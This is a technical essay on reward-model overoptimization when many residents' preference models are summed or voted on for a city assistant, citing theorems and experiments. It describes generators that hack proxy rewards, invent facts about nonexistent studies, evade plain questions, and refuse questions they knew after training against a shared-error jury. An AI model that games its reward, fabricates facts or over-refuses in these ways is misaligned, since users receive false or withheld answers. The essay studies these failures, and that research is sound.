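Penalizing divergence from the original generator does not prevent the problem caused by heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when tails are heavy, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It almost always behaves like the original but very rarely produces an output with an extremely high score. Making such outputs rarer reduces the penalty, and with heavy tails their scores can be high enough to more than offset their rarity.

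Summing over residents makes extreme errors rarer when the individual errors have heavy tails. An extreme average error usually comes from one model, whose own error must be about n times as large. If errors are independent and the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, a given extreme error is about a million times rarer in the average of 1,000 models than in a single model. The tail keeps its shape, so an unlimited search would still end badly, but it would take much more searching to get there. Averaging does not make extreme values of a heavy-tailed shared error any rarer.

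Kwa and colleagues suggest bounded scores as one protection. Under reinforcement learning, a cap stops rare outputs with extremely high scores from being worth pursuing. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the options, as Gui and colleagues stress, so squashing a single model's scores into a fixed range doesn't change which option it picks. In a sum, squashing each resident's scores limits how much one model with extreme scores can affect the total. It gives no comparable protection against a shared error, because a draft that every model wrongly scores highest still ranks first for every resident.

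*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies scores that already lie between 0 and 1. When few candidates score near the maximum, its analysis favours picking the top scorer, and when many do, it favours a more cautious rule that gives high scorers only proportionally more weight. The paper calls the second case heavy-tailed, a different use of the term.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (pieces of words) with each model, and another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, except for one ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only about two points above ordinary output, and it was so improbable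 that producing it 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence (about twice the divergence of best-of-1,000) for almost no gain in average score. The tests covered only two models and a limited search, but they are evidence against heavy tails being the usual cause of overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depend on quality.

### Errors that are larger on bad drafts

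A model is probably least reliable on strange drafts, and strange drafts are probably mostly bad. These two conditions are enough to make search harmful, even when errors are Gaussian and average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 for middling options, those with utility between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. A score of 8 then almost certainly belongs to a middling option with a large positive error, since an option with a true utility of 8 practically never occurs. As the score threshold for selection rises, the expected utility of the selected options falls back to zero.

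If the largest errors fall on the worst options, the result drops below zero. Gui and colleagues prove that under Gaussian errors the winner's utility tends towards whichever utility level has the widest error, because at extreme scores the spread of the error matters more than higher true utility. In one simulated case where further search lowered the winner's utility, the score still ranked 83% of ordinary pairs correctly. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which a heavy-tailed error tends to be large when the true value is small, and optimization drives the true value to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had earlier called this the strong form of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, to distinguish it from a weak form in which further optimization is merely useless.

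Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the turn comes. They divide options into good and bad ones whose scores are normally distributed, with the good ones scoring higher on average and the bad ones more spread out. The best bad option's score catches up with the best good option's at roughly

K* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

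The number of draws the bad options need to catch up depends heavily on the difference in spread. If the means are 1 point apart, they need about 7 draws when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2.

The formula has an awkward consequence when applied to a sum, which the three researchers do not discuss. Suppose half of all drafts are acceptable to every resident and the other half are acceptable to none, and that acceptable drafts score 1 point higher on average. Each model has an individual error with standard deviation 1 on every draft. The shared error has a standard deviation of 0.3 on acceptable drafts and 0.6 on unacceptable ones, which are stranger.

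| | One resident's model | Sum of 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs of drafts ranked correctly | 74% | 93% |
| Crossover K* | about 360 trillion drafts | about 270 drafts |
| Chance that the best of a million drafts is unacceptable | about 13% | over 99% |

The sum judges ordinary drafts much better than a single model does, but it is a much worse guide for a very large search. A single model's individual error is mostly random noise, so a search over its score selects only weakly for anything, including the shared error. Averaging removes the noise, so a search over the sum selects more strongly for what remains, which at the extreme favours unacceptable drafts. This result depends on the shared error having a wider spread on bad drafts. Where the spread is the same on all drafts, as in the earlier example, summing helps at any level of search.

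Testing on ordinary drafts will not easily reveal such a problem. Gui and colleagues show that the outcome of a search over K options depends almost entirely on the true quality of the options ranked in roughly the top 1/K. A defect confined to the top one in 10,000 options can therefore decide a best-of-100,000 search while having hardly any effect on a best-of-100 trial.

They also measured how common the problem is at small scale, using 13 learned reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, with 32 responses per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. In three of those six, picking the top scorer was clearly worse than picking at random once there were two or more responses to choose from, and the largest loss was 17 percentage points of correctness. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted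 the problem about as well as the researchers' new measure did. Searching over up to 32 responses is therefore usually safe for these models, but the result covers only single models on questions with right answers, and a search over thousands of drafts selects from a part of the ranking that 32 responses barely sample.

### When the options are vast

The discussion so far concerns drafts that a generator proposes. A more capable system that ran the traffic lights, negotiated with bus companies and planned years ahead could reach outcomes that sampling ordinary proposals would never produce. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine what happens when such a system maximizes a fixed, imperfect objective that judges only outcomes, not the actions leading to them.

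In their model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes, with values between −1 and 1, and an agent that fully understands its environment chooses whatever maximizes a proxy for those preferences. Contemporary value is the best expected result of acting with no information about either the environment or the preferences. A robot with a randomly initialized network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Primordial value is the best expected result when a fully capable agent maximizes an objective chosen without any information about what people want. Such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, and by assumption nearly all such rearrangements are worth about zero to people, far less than the world as it stands. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between the primordial and contemporary values. The danger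 comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that can't get its code accepted can't do much damage to a power grid.

The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about true preferences that a proxy must contain to keep its agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V₀)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average chance that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability V₀, where V₀ is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

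A toy version in the paper explains the factor 1/p. All outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be reachable. The designer must fix the objective before anyone knows which one. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in the reachable group, so the objective must give a safe outcome the highest score in nearly every group, and specifying each one takes D bits. With V† = 0.5 and V₀ = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits, so the total is 2.3 million bits.

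The sum of residents' scores is a single proxy in this sense, no matter how many residents contribute, and their total utility is the true preference. If 1,000 residents each answer ten either-or questions, they supply at most 10,000 bits. To supply 2.3 million bits, they would each need to answer over 2,300 questions, even if no answer repeated what others had already revealed. A low-rank system is more restrictive because new residents' answers affect the total only through the summed weights. Six weights stored at 32 bits each hold 192 bits, so the remaining information must come from the basis.

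### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's force depends on 1/p being huge. That in turn depends on Marklund and colleagues' assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are much more regular. Someone who dislikes one plan that closes the hospital will dislike most other plans that close it.

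They address this with a second theorem, which assumes that outcomes fall into known clusters, that outcomes within a cluster have the same value, and that different clusters are independent. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of a whole cluster instead of a single outcome. They argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If so, the multiplier is as large for clusters as for single outcomes.

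That step is open to challenge. Suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the requirement drops from 2.3 million bits to under four. Reality presumably lies between these extremes. A broad goal such as "quieter streets with the shops still open" can be reached in many ways, and an obstacle to one need not block the others.

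Another assumption is that what people value is independent of what the agent can bring about. A city assistant's options are skewed towards things people can live with, because its language model learned from human writing and because laws and budgets limit what a council can do. This objection to the assumption weakens as a system becomes freer to act outside those limits.

The theorem counts all the information about preferences in the proxy, whatever its source. A pretrained network has been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people like and dread, so a preference model built on one may contain far more information about preferences than the residents' 10,000 bits. But the network has also learned about the environment, and the theorem assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the preferences. How much usable information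 pretraining adds is therefore an empirical question, and pretraining is also one of the sources of shared error.

Finally, the agent in the theorem knows its environment completely and finds the exact maximum. An assistant that picks the best of 1,000 statements is far from this, and the models score the statement it publishes more than the resulting state of the world. The earlier calculations describe such a system better. The theorem matters more for systems that act on the world and plan over long periods.

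A follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), replaces the best and worst possible results as reference points with baseline value and orthogonal value. Baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and orthogonal value is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. The severity of a failure depends on how far it falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but falls only slightly on this scale. The earlier reference points were revised because comparing an agent with the best possible result cannot separate a catastrophe from a missed opportunity, and comparing it with the worst describes a malicious agent, whereas the usual worry is an agent that does harm as a by-product.

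In the Gaussian example, the residents get 0.60, where a perfect objective would have given them 1.03. Both are improvements provided that a random draft is no worse than publishing nothing, so on this view the example is not a catastrophe.

### Limiting the search, or asking again

An imperfect objective can still be useful to an agent that does not optimize it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent trades off the proxy score against KL divergence from a safe default, which is a uniformly random choice among the best uninformed policies. For any limit on information, however tight, there is a proxy within that limit and a weight on its score for which the agent does better than the default. The only condition is that some of the default policies may turn out to be better than others, so that information about them is useful.

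The theorem is encouraging for a city but not very practical. It shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the learned sum is one, and it gives no way to find the right setting. In the three-draft example, a search of four was better than a search of one or a hundred, but knowing that required the true acceptabilities.

The results also assume that the objective is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of and letting people correct it as it acts. In their toy version, the designer needed 2.3 million bits because any of a million groups might have been the reachable one. If residents could judge the options after the agent had learned which group was reachable, about 2.3 bits would be enough, as long as they judged correctly.

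## Theory: why votes, minimums and disagreement penalties do not remove a shared error

Instead of adding up the scores from residents' models, a city could have the models vote. Freedman gives the most hopeful account of what this might achieve. An answer that exploits a quirk in one model gains that model's support but not the others', so a generator has to satisfy the whole jury of models at once. Freedman also points out that the votes leave a record, so an auditor could notice if a generator's answers kept doing well with a few models and badly with the rest, a pattern that a single pooled score would hide. And the generator only proposes candidates, while the jury chooses among them. Freedman presents resistance to reward hacking (winning high scores by exploiting a model's flaws) as a likely benefit of the design but does not test it.

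### One wrong model or three

Three people and four options are enough to test the argument. These are the true utilities:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| X | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

C should win because it has the highest total and the highest minimum, and it beats each rival head to head. X is bad for everyone.

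Freedman's argument works if only person 1's model is wrong and it overrates X by 5 points. X then scores 4, −1 and −1, so its total is 2 and C still wins. X also comes first on one ballot and last on the other two, a pattern an auditor could notice.

Suppose all three models overrate X by 5. X then scores 4 for everyone and ranks first on every ballot. The next table compares five rules. Plurality counts first places. The Borda count gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, and tied options split their points. Pairwise majority picks the option that beats every other one head to head.

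| Rule | No error | Only person 1's model overrates X, by 100 | All models overrate X by 3.5 | All models overrate X by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | C | X | X | X |
| Borda count | C | C | X | X |
| Pairwise majority | C | C | X | X |
| Highest minimum | C | C | X | X |
| Plurality | A, B and C tie | B, C and X tie | A, B and X tie | X |

Under the first four rules, the winner changes from C to X when the shared error passes 3. Each person values C exactly 3 points above X, so X overtakes C on all three ballots at once. Under plurality, X wins outright only when the error passes 4, because X must also overtake A on person 1's ballot and B on person 2's. The same is true of instant-runoff voting, Freedman's preferred rule, but when the error is between 3 and 4, it eliminates C in the first round because no ballot ranks C first.

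If people's losses differ, the size of the shared error needed to change the winner depends on the rule. Imagine 1,000 residents who all value draft C at 2. A rival draft is worth 1 to 900 of them and −98 to the other 100, perhaps because it closes the only road to their homes. If a shared error raises the rival's predicted value for everyone, the rival wins a majority vote once the error exceeds 1. It wins under the sum once the error exceeds 10.9, the average loss, and under the minimum only once the error exceeds 100. The vote changes with the smallest error here because it ignores how much the 100 would lose. The choice of rule therefore matters, but only for how large a shared error has to be to change the winner.

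This failure has occurred in an experiment with a jury of AI judges. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and rewarded the answers that a judge accepted. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other laboratories also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, still led the trained models to refuse 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers they had known. These judges assessed facts rather than preferences, and their shared error was to reject good answers rather than accept bad ones, but the vote still preserved it.

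Jury theorems have the same limit. Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that shared evidence breaks this independence and gives a revised theorem, in which a growing jury's chance of being right still rises, but only up to the chance that the shared circumstances favour the truth (plus half the chance that they favour neither side). Suppose there are many choices in which every resident prefers C to X. If each model is right 75% of the time on nine tenths of these choices and 25% of the time on the rest, a single model is right 70% of the time and a huge jury 90%. On the remaining tenth, adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more certain. A search for the highest-scoring draft is likely to end up in that tenth far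 more often than one time in ten.

### Why unanimity leaves no way out

The example holds for any voting rule that satisfies Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) sets out this standard requirement: if every voter prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must put the first above the second. When every model ranks X first, every model prefers X to each alternative, so the rule must choose X.

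*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that fitting one linear reward function to everyone's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula can break the requirement, even when the comparisons cover all directions evenly. Breaking it does not protect against a shared error, because whether the method passes over a unanimous favourite depends on how it fits the comparisons. It can just as easily pass over one that people really prefer.

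Under ancient Jewish law, judges who unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out when such a rule makes sense. In its police line-up example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few witnesses, each further identification lowers that probability, because a long series of unanimous identifications is more likely to come from a biased line-up than from good memories.

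The same reasoning applies to the city. If each model were right three times in four and their errors were independent, a draft that every resident preferred would get about 750 votes out of 1,000. A vote of 1,000 to nil would therefore mean that something was moving the models together. In Freedman's demonstration, juries drawn from three centuries hardly agreed, with average correlations between jurors' rankings of 0.01 to 0.06, so a unanimous first choice would have stood out. But the city's unanimous vote might also mean that the choice was unusually easy and every model was right. Gunn and colleagues' calculation requires the probability of a systematic failure, which cannot be read from the ballots.

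### What ranked ballots do achieve

Ranked ballots do limit the damage from one wildly wrong model. When person 1's model overrated X by 100 points, X had the highest sum. On a ranked ballot, that error could at most move X from last place to first, and the other two ballots outweighed it.

The minimum gives only partial protection. One model that overrates a draft cannot make it win as long as another model still gives it a low score. But if the draft harms only one person, an error in that person's model can make it win. For example, a draft worth −1, 3 and 3 would beat C if person 1's model overrated it by more than 3. One model that underrates a good draft can also make it lose, and with 1,000 models, at least one nearly always badly underrates any given draft. If individual errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and residents value a given draft equally, the lowest of the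 1,000 scores is typically 3.2 points too low. This shortfall matters only because it varies from draft to draft, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 0.03 for the error in the average. The minimum therefore keeps all of the shared error and about eleven times as much of the individual errors as the average does.

A more careful design limits each voter's influence directly. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, require that removing any one voter changes an option's score by no more than a chosen amount L. The ordinary mean fails this test, since one voter can report an enormous score. So does the median when only a few people have scored an option. Their alternative is a median with a pull towards zero: it picks the z that minimizes

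z²/(2L) + |z − s₁| + |z − s₂| + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the reported scores. With L = 0.1, a lone voter who reports a score of 4, or of 4 million, moves the result from zero to 0.1. Forty voters who all report 4 move it to 4.

The second result is deliberate, because Allouah and colleagues also require a good voting method to recover any preference that voters hold unanimously, once enough of them take part. Their method defends against a few dishonest or eccentric voters among many honest ones. If 1,000 models all output 4 for a draft worth −1, the method treats that score as a unanimous preference and returns 4.

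### What the scores cannot reveal

Perhaps some cleverer statistic could detect a shared error from the pattern of scores. The earlier result of Afrin and Shihab, that scores alone cannot separate shared error from real quality, rules this out unless the city makes further assumptions. The proof is a single substitution. For any function h(a) that averages zero over the drafts, replace the true utilities and the shared error in the earlier decomposition with

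uᵢ′(a) = uᵢ(a) + h(a)  and  c′(a) = c(a) − h(a)

The two changes cancel, so every score sᵢ(a) stays the same. In the three-person example, X might be worth −1 to everyone with a shared error of 5, or worth 4 to everyone with no error at all. The models report 4, 4 and 4 either way. Every total, ballot, minimum and correlation is the same in both cases, and adding more models of the same kind would not separate them. (Requiring h to average zero only prevents a constant from moving between the two terms, and a constant would not change the winner anyway.)

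With real people, the problem is broader than the proof requires, because the same substitution can be made separately for each resident, between that person's true utility and their model's individual error.

With assumptions about how judges agree, it is possible to correct some shared errors. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, allow the judges' pattern of agreement to depend on the right answer. In one of their theoretical cases, judges lean only moderately towards "no" when "no" is right, but when "yes" is right they agree strongly, sometimes on the wrong answer. If the judges strongly agree on "no", a majority vote gives "no", but the best rule gives "yes" because it depends on how strongly they agree, whichever way they vote. On real tasks, their most flexible model learned the patterns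 of agreement from the votes of six AI judges alone, and combined those votes more accurately than a simple majority did. It scored 90% against 80% at recognizing relevant passages, 79% against 69% for toxic comments and 68% against 60% for accurate summaries.

Those gains show that agreement patterns can contain usable information. To work for a city, the method would need shared errors to produce a different pattern from real popularity, but there is no such difference when all the models overrate a draft by the same amount. The method also assumes that each item has one right answer, but residents can disagree without anyone being mistaken.

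Unanimous votes are the hardest case because every signal based on agreement takes the same value on all of them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) notes this problem in groups of language-model answers to medical questions. Its method retrieves documents that contradict the consensus and has the models answer again with those documents in view. A city could similarly show its preference models the best objections to a draft and check whether the draft's scores fall. This adds outside information, but models that share an error about the draft may also share one about the objections.

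### Penalties on disagreement

Another popular defence subtracts a penalty where the models disagree, for instance by ranking drafts on their average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation across models. The idea is that models which have learned something well should agree about it, so a wide spread suggests that their scores are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this idea to both the spread among learned value estimates and the spread among human ratings. It explicitly assumes that the size of the reward's error is bounded by some function of the uncertainty. A shared error breaks this assumption because it can be arbitrarily large while the models agree perfectly.

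Afrin and Shihab separate the two quantities exactly. Suppose for the moment that everyone has the same tastes. If c is the shared error and e the individual error, and the two are independent, then across n models

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(e)/n

expected disagreement = (n − 1)/n × Var(e)

where disagreement means the variance of the models' scores on one draft. Take the earlier case of 1,000 models with a typical shared error of 0.3 and individual errors of 1. The average error has a variance of 0.091 and the expected disagreement is 0.999. Doubling the shared error raises the first figure to 0.361 and leaves the second untouched. A disagreement penalty thus responds to the errors that averaging has already removed, and not to the one that remains.

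In the three-person example, X still overtakes C at a shared error of 3, however heavy the disagreement penalty is. All three people give C the same rating, and all three give X the same rating, so neither has any spread to penalize.

A shared basis can sometimes make an error visible as disagreement between scores. In the example of Ana, Ben and Carl, the error in traffic reduction pushed Carl's score the opposite way from the other two, creating a spread that a penalty would catch. The error in clarity caused most of the error in the total but created no spread, so a penalty would miss it.

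With real people, the penalty also lowers the scores of options on which tastes honestly differ. If we add an option D to the example, worth 5, 3 and 3, everyone prefers it to C. But with a penalty of two standard deviations, D scores 3.67 − 1.89 = 1.78, while C, which has no spread, still scores 2. D loses because one person would gain more from it than the others. On contested questions, where any substantive draft divides people, the penalty favours bland drafts and any drafts that the models misjudge uniformly.

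Davani and colleagues found that the spread across their per-annotator predictions tracked actual disagreement among annotators more closely than standard measures of model uncertainty did. It did about as well as a model trained specifically to predict disagreement, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with actual disagreement. This suggests that a penalty on that spread would fall partly on posts about which people differ. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible in deliberation, but a rule that steers away from every divisive draft tends to hide them.

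The penalty also depends on the arbitrary constant in each person's scores. If person 1's scores were all 2 points lower, C would score 0, 2 and 2, D would score 3, 3 and 3, and the penalty would strongly favour D. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that for models that predict both an average score and a spread for each answer, pairwise comparisons cannot determine the scores' zero point or scale. Both can be determined if the data also record whether each answer clears a low and a high quality threshold. Residents could supply such labels by marking drafts as poor, acceptable or good. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the labels came from other reward models or AI judges, which could introduce their own shared errors. Even perfect labels for ordinary drafts would not correct an error on an unusual, unlabelled draft.

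### Checking the models against the residents

The remaining option is to use an external anchor, most obviously by comparing the models' average score for each draft with a better estimate of what residents think. But any noise in that estimate looks just like a shared error. If a panel of residents happens to rate a draft 0.3 too low, every model appears to be 0.3 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the anchor's noise has variance τ² and is independent of the models' errors, it adds exactly τ² to the apparent shared error and leaves disagreement unchanged.

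Their remedy is to use two anchors with independent errors. The city could ask two separately drawn panels of residents to rate the same drafts, then compute the gap by which the models' average exceeds each panel's. In the table below, the city sees only the gaps, not the first three columns of numbers.

| Draft | Models' average error | Panel 1's error | Panel 2's error | Gap with panel 1 | Gap with panel 2 | Product of gaps |
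|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The models' average error has a variance of 0.09. With panel 1 alone, the city would square the gaps and get an average of 0.18, twice the true figure. Multiplying each draft's two gaps together gives an average of 0.09, which is right. The models' error appears in both gaps and so contributes to the product every time, whereas the two panels' errors have no tendency to match and cancel out over many drafts. (The four drafts here are chosen to cancel exactly.)

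The method depends on the anchors being independent. Two AI judges are a risky choice because they may share errors with each other and with the residents' models. If both judges shared half of the models' error on every draft, each gap would shrink by half and the method would find only a quarter of the true variance. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) tries to measure these shared errors. Its estimator assumes that a single common factor explains them, and every real panel of judges it examined failed the preliminary test of that assumption. Afrin and Shihab found that two anchor models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems. On open-ended prompts, which are closer to a council's questions, the correlation was −0.21, so the two anchors did not agree on which answers were better.

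There is more reason to treat panels of residents as independent, because drawing them at random makes their sampling errors independent by design. They can still share a bias with the models, such as a hasty preference for long drafts, and a new round of hasty clicks would only confirm it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that treating human labels as the truth measures only how well a judge agrees with the labellers. This can be corrected when the labellers' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the judge's, given the true answer. Hasty clicks in both the training data and the panel would violate that independence. Residents therefore need enough time to read and think about the drafts, under conditions unlike those that produced the training data.

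Estimating the variance precisely enough for a guarantee takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab built a certificate that turns a two-anchor estimate into an upper limit on how misleading a search can be. With 80 pairs of answers to maths problems, the safety margin for the small sample was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. It would also cover only searches over the same kind of drafts as those in the sample.

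A fresh vote on the draft the city is about to publish requires much less. If the models predict that 90% of residents will prefer it to the council's current statement, a random panel of 100 can test that prediction to within about ten percentage points. That would be enough to expose a draft like X, though not to settle a close race. The ballot should include a few ordinary drafts as well as the top scorers, since a long search may fill the whole shortlist with drafts that have the same flaw. In Freedman's system, new participants could check the jury's verdicts if the questions put to them included the jury's recently elected answers.

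## Experiments that optimize a single learned preference model

A panel of residents can check one draft cheaply, but tracing how quality changes as a search gets longer takes a great many judgements at every stage. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the people. Many later experiments on overoptimization follow their design, and those described here each optimize one model of one set of preferences. (From here on, n again means the number of drafts in best-of-n.)

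### How a gold model replaces people

An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. A large reward model, the gold model, scores pairs of responses to the same prompt. Whichever response scores higher counts as the preferred one.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels in the way a reward model would normally learn from human choices.
3. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimizes a generator against the proxy.
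4. The gold model grades the results. Its grade, the gold reward, stands for real quality.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, 90,000 of them for training.

The design measures how much a proxy differs from the gold model that labels its training data, but not how much the gold model differs from human preferences. The researchers call this their main limitation. One example in their data is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by the proxy's score was "A sponge", the usual answer, which had a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was about potholes damaging passing vehicles, yet the gold model gave it a higher reward of 0.55.

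Some of the shared errors in the city's case, such as a hasty preference for long drafts, enter through the labels. A gold-model experiment has no such errors because its labels are correct by definition. The gold model and the proxy may also share mistakes from pretraining, which grading by the gold model would miss. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could stop their results from carrying over to real settings. Both problems probably make overoptimization look milder than it would be with people.

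### The rise and fall of gold reward

As optimization against the proxy increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the gain in gold reward is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000 responses.

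Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked when picking the best of 32 drafts (2.5 nats), picking the best of 60,000 (10 nats) would do no better than taking a draft at random.

The Gaussian theory, in which real quality never falls, has no counterpart to β. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. β shrank steadily as proxies grew. The size of the generator mattered less, and real quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

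More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. In this experiment, a separate model trained only on one resident's few dozen choices would have been almost useless, although a narrower task or a better starting network might need less data.

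The reinforcement learning formula also gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to ask people again. If developers cover the same total distance in k rounds and train a new proxy on fresh labels in each round, the final gain rises by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, and did not test it.

### When quality stalls instead of falling

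Later experiments changed the optimizer, the models and the judge, and the gold reward did not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained generators by reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence, using the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. The gold reward levelled off while the proxy's score kept climbing, and by the end 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy's score was not matched by a gain in the gold reward. The gold reward fell from its peak by at most 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this small drop to the penalty, which limits how far a generator can drift. In Gao and colleagues' tests, such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

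The generators learned different habits depending on the proxy's pretrained network. Wang and colleagues trained one proxy from a Qwen model and another from a Llama model, using the same pool of preference data and matching the proxies' accuracy. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and generators optimized against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95%. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to responses that appeared diligent. Generators optimized against it left 67–98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. If all 1,000 residents' models were built on one of these networks, optimizing their sum could produce the same habit, whatever the residents thought of it.

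The gold reward scored responses much lower for accepting a user's wrong suggestion, but neither proxy did. Even so, generators accepted wrong suggestions about as often after training as before. Optimization increased behaviors that a proxy rewarded, but not this one, which the proxies barely penalized. When preference models share an error, failing to penalize a bad behavior may therefore do less harm than rewarding it, at least where nothing else pushes the generator towards that behavior.

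Developers can also skip the reward model and train a generator directly on people's comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the generator moved further from its starting point. With loose limits on KL divergence, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the methods.

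A proxy's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how well it will work when a model is optimized against it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point generally, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives an example from creative writing. The gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched 79% of held-out vote results. Proxies that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model's labels more often than proxies that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the proxies that answered at once produced better writing models, as judged by the gold model. The two kinds of proxy also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a smaller check with another judge was inconclusive.

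### How much search the data can support

None of these results tells a developer how much further a search can go if the proxy has more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive an answer and test part of it. Let M be the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K the divergence budget, meaning the largest KL divergence the developer allows. The achievable gain in real reward then grows roughly as

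√( min{log M, K} )

Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. Their model assumes that the values of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each response is relevant to a given question with probability p. They prove that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

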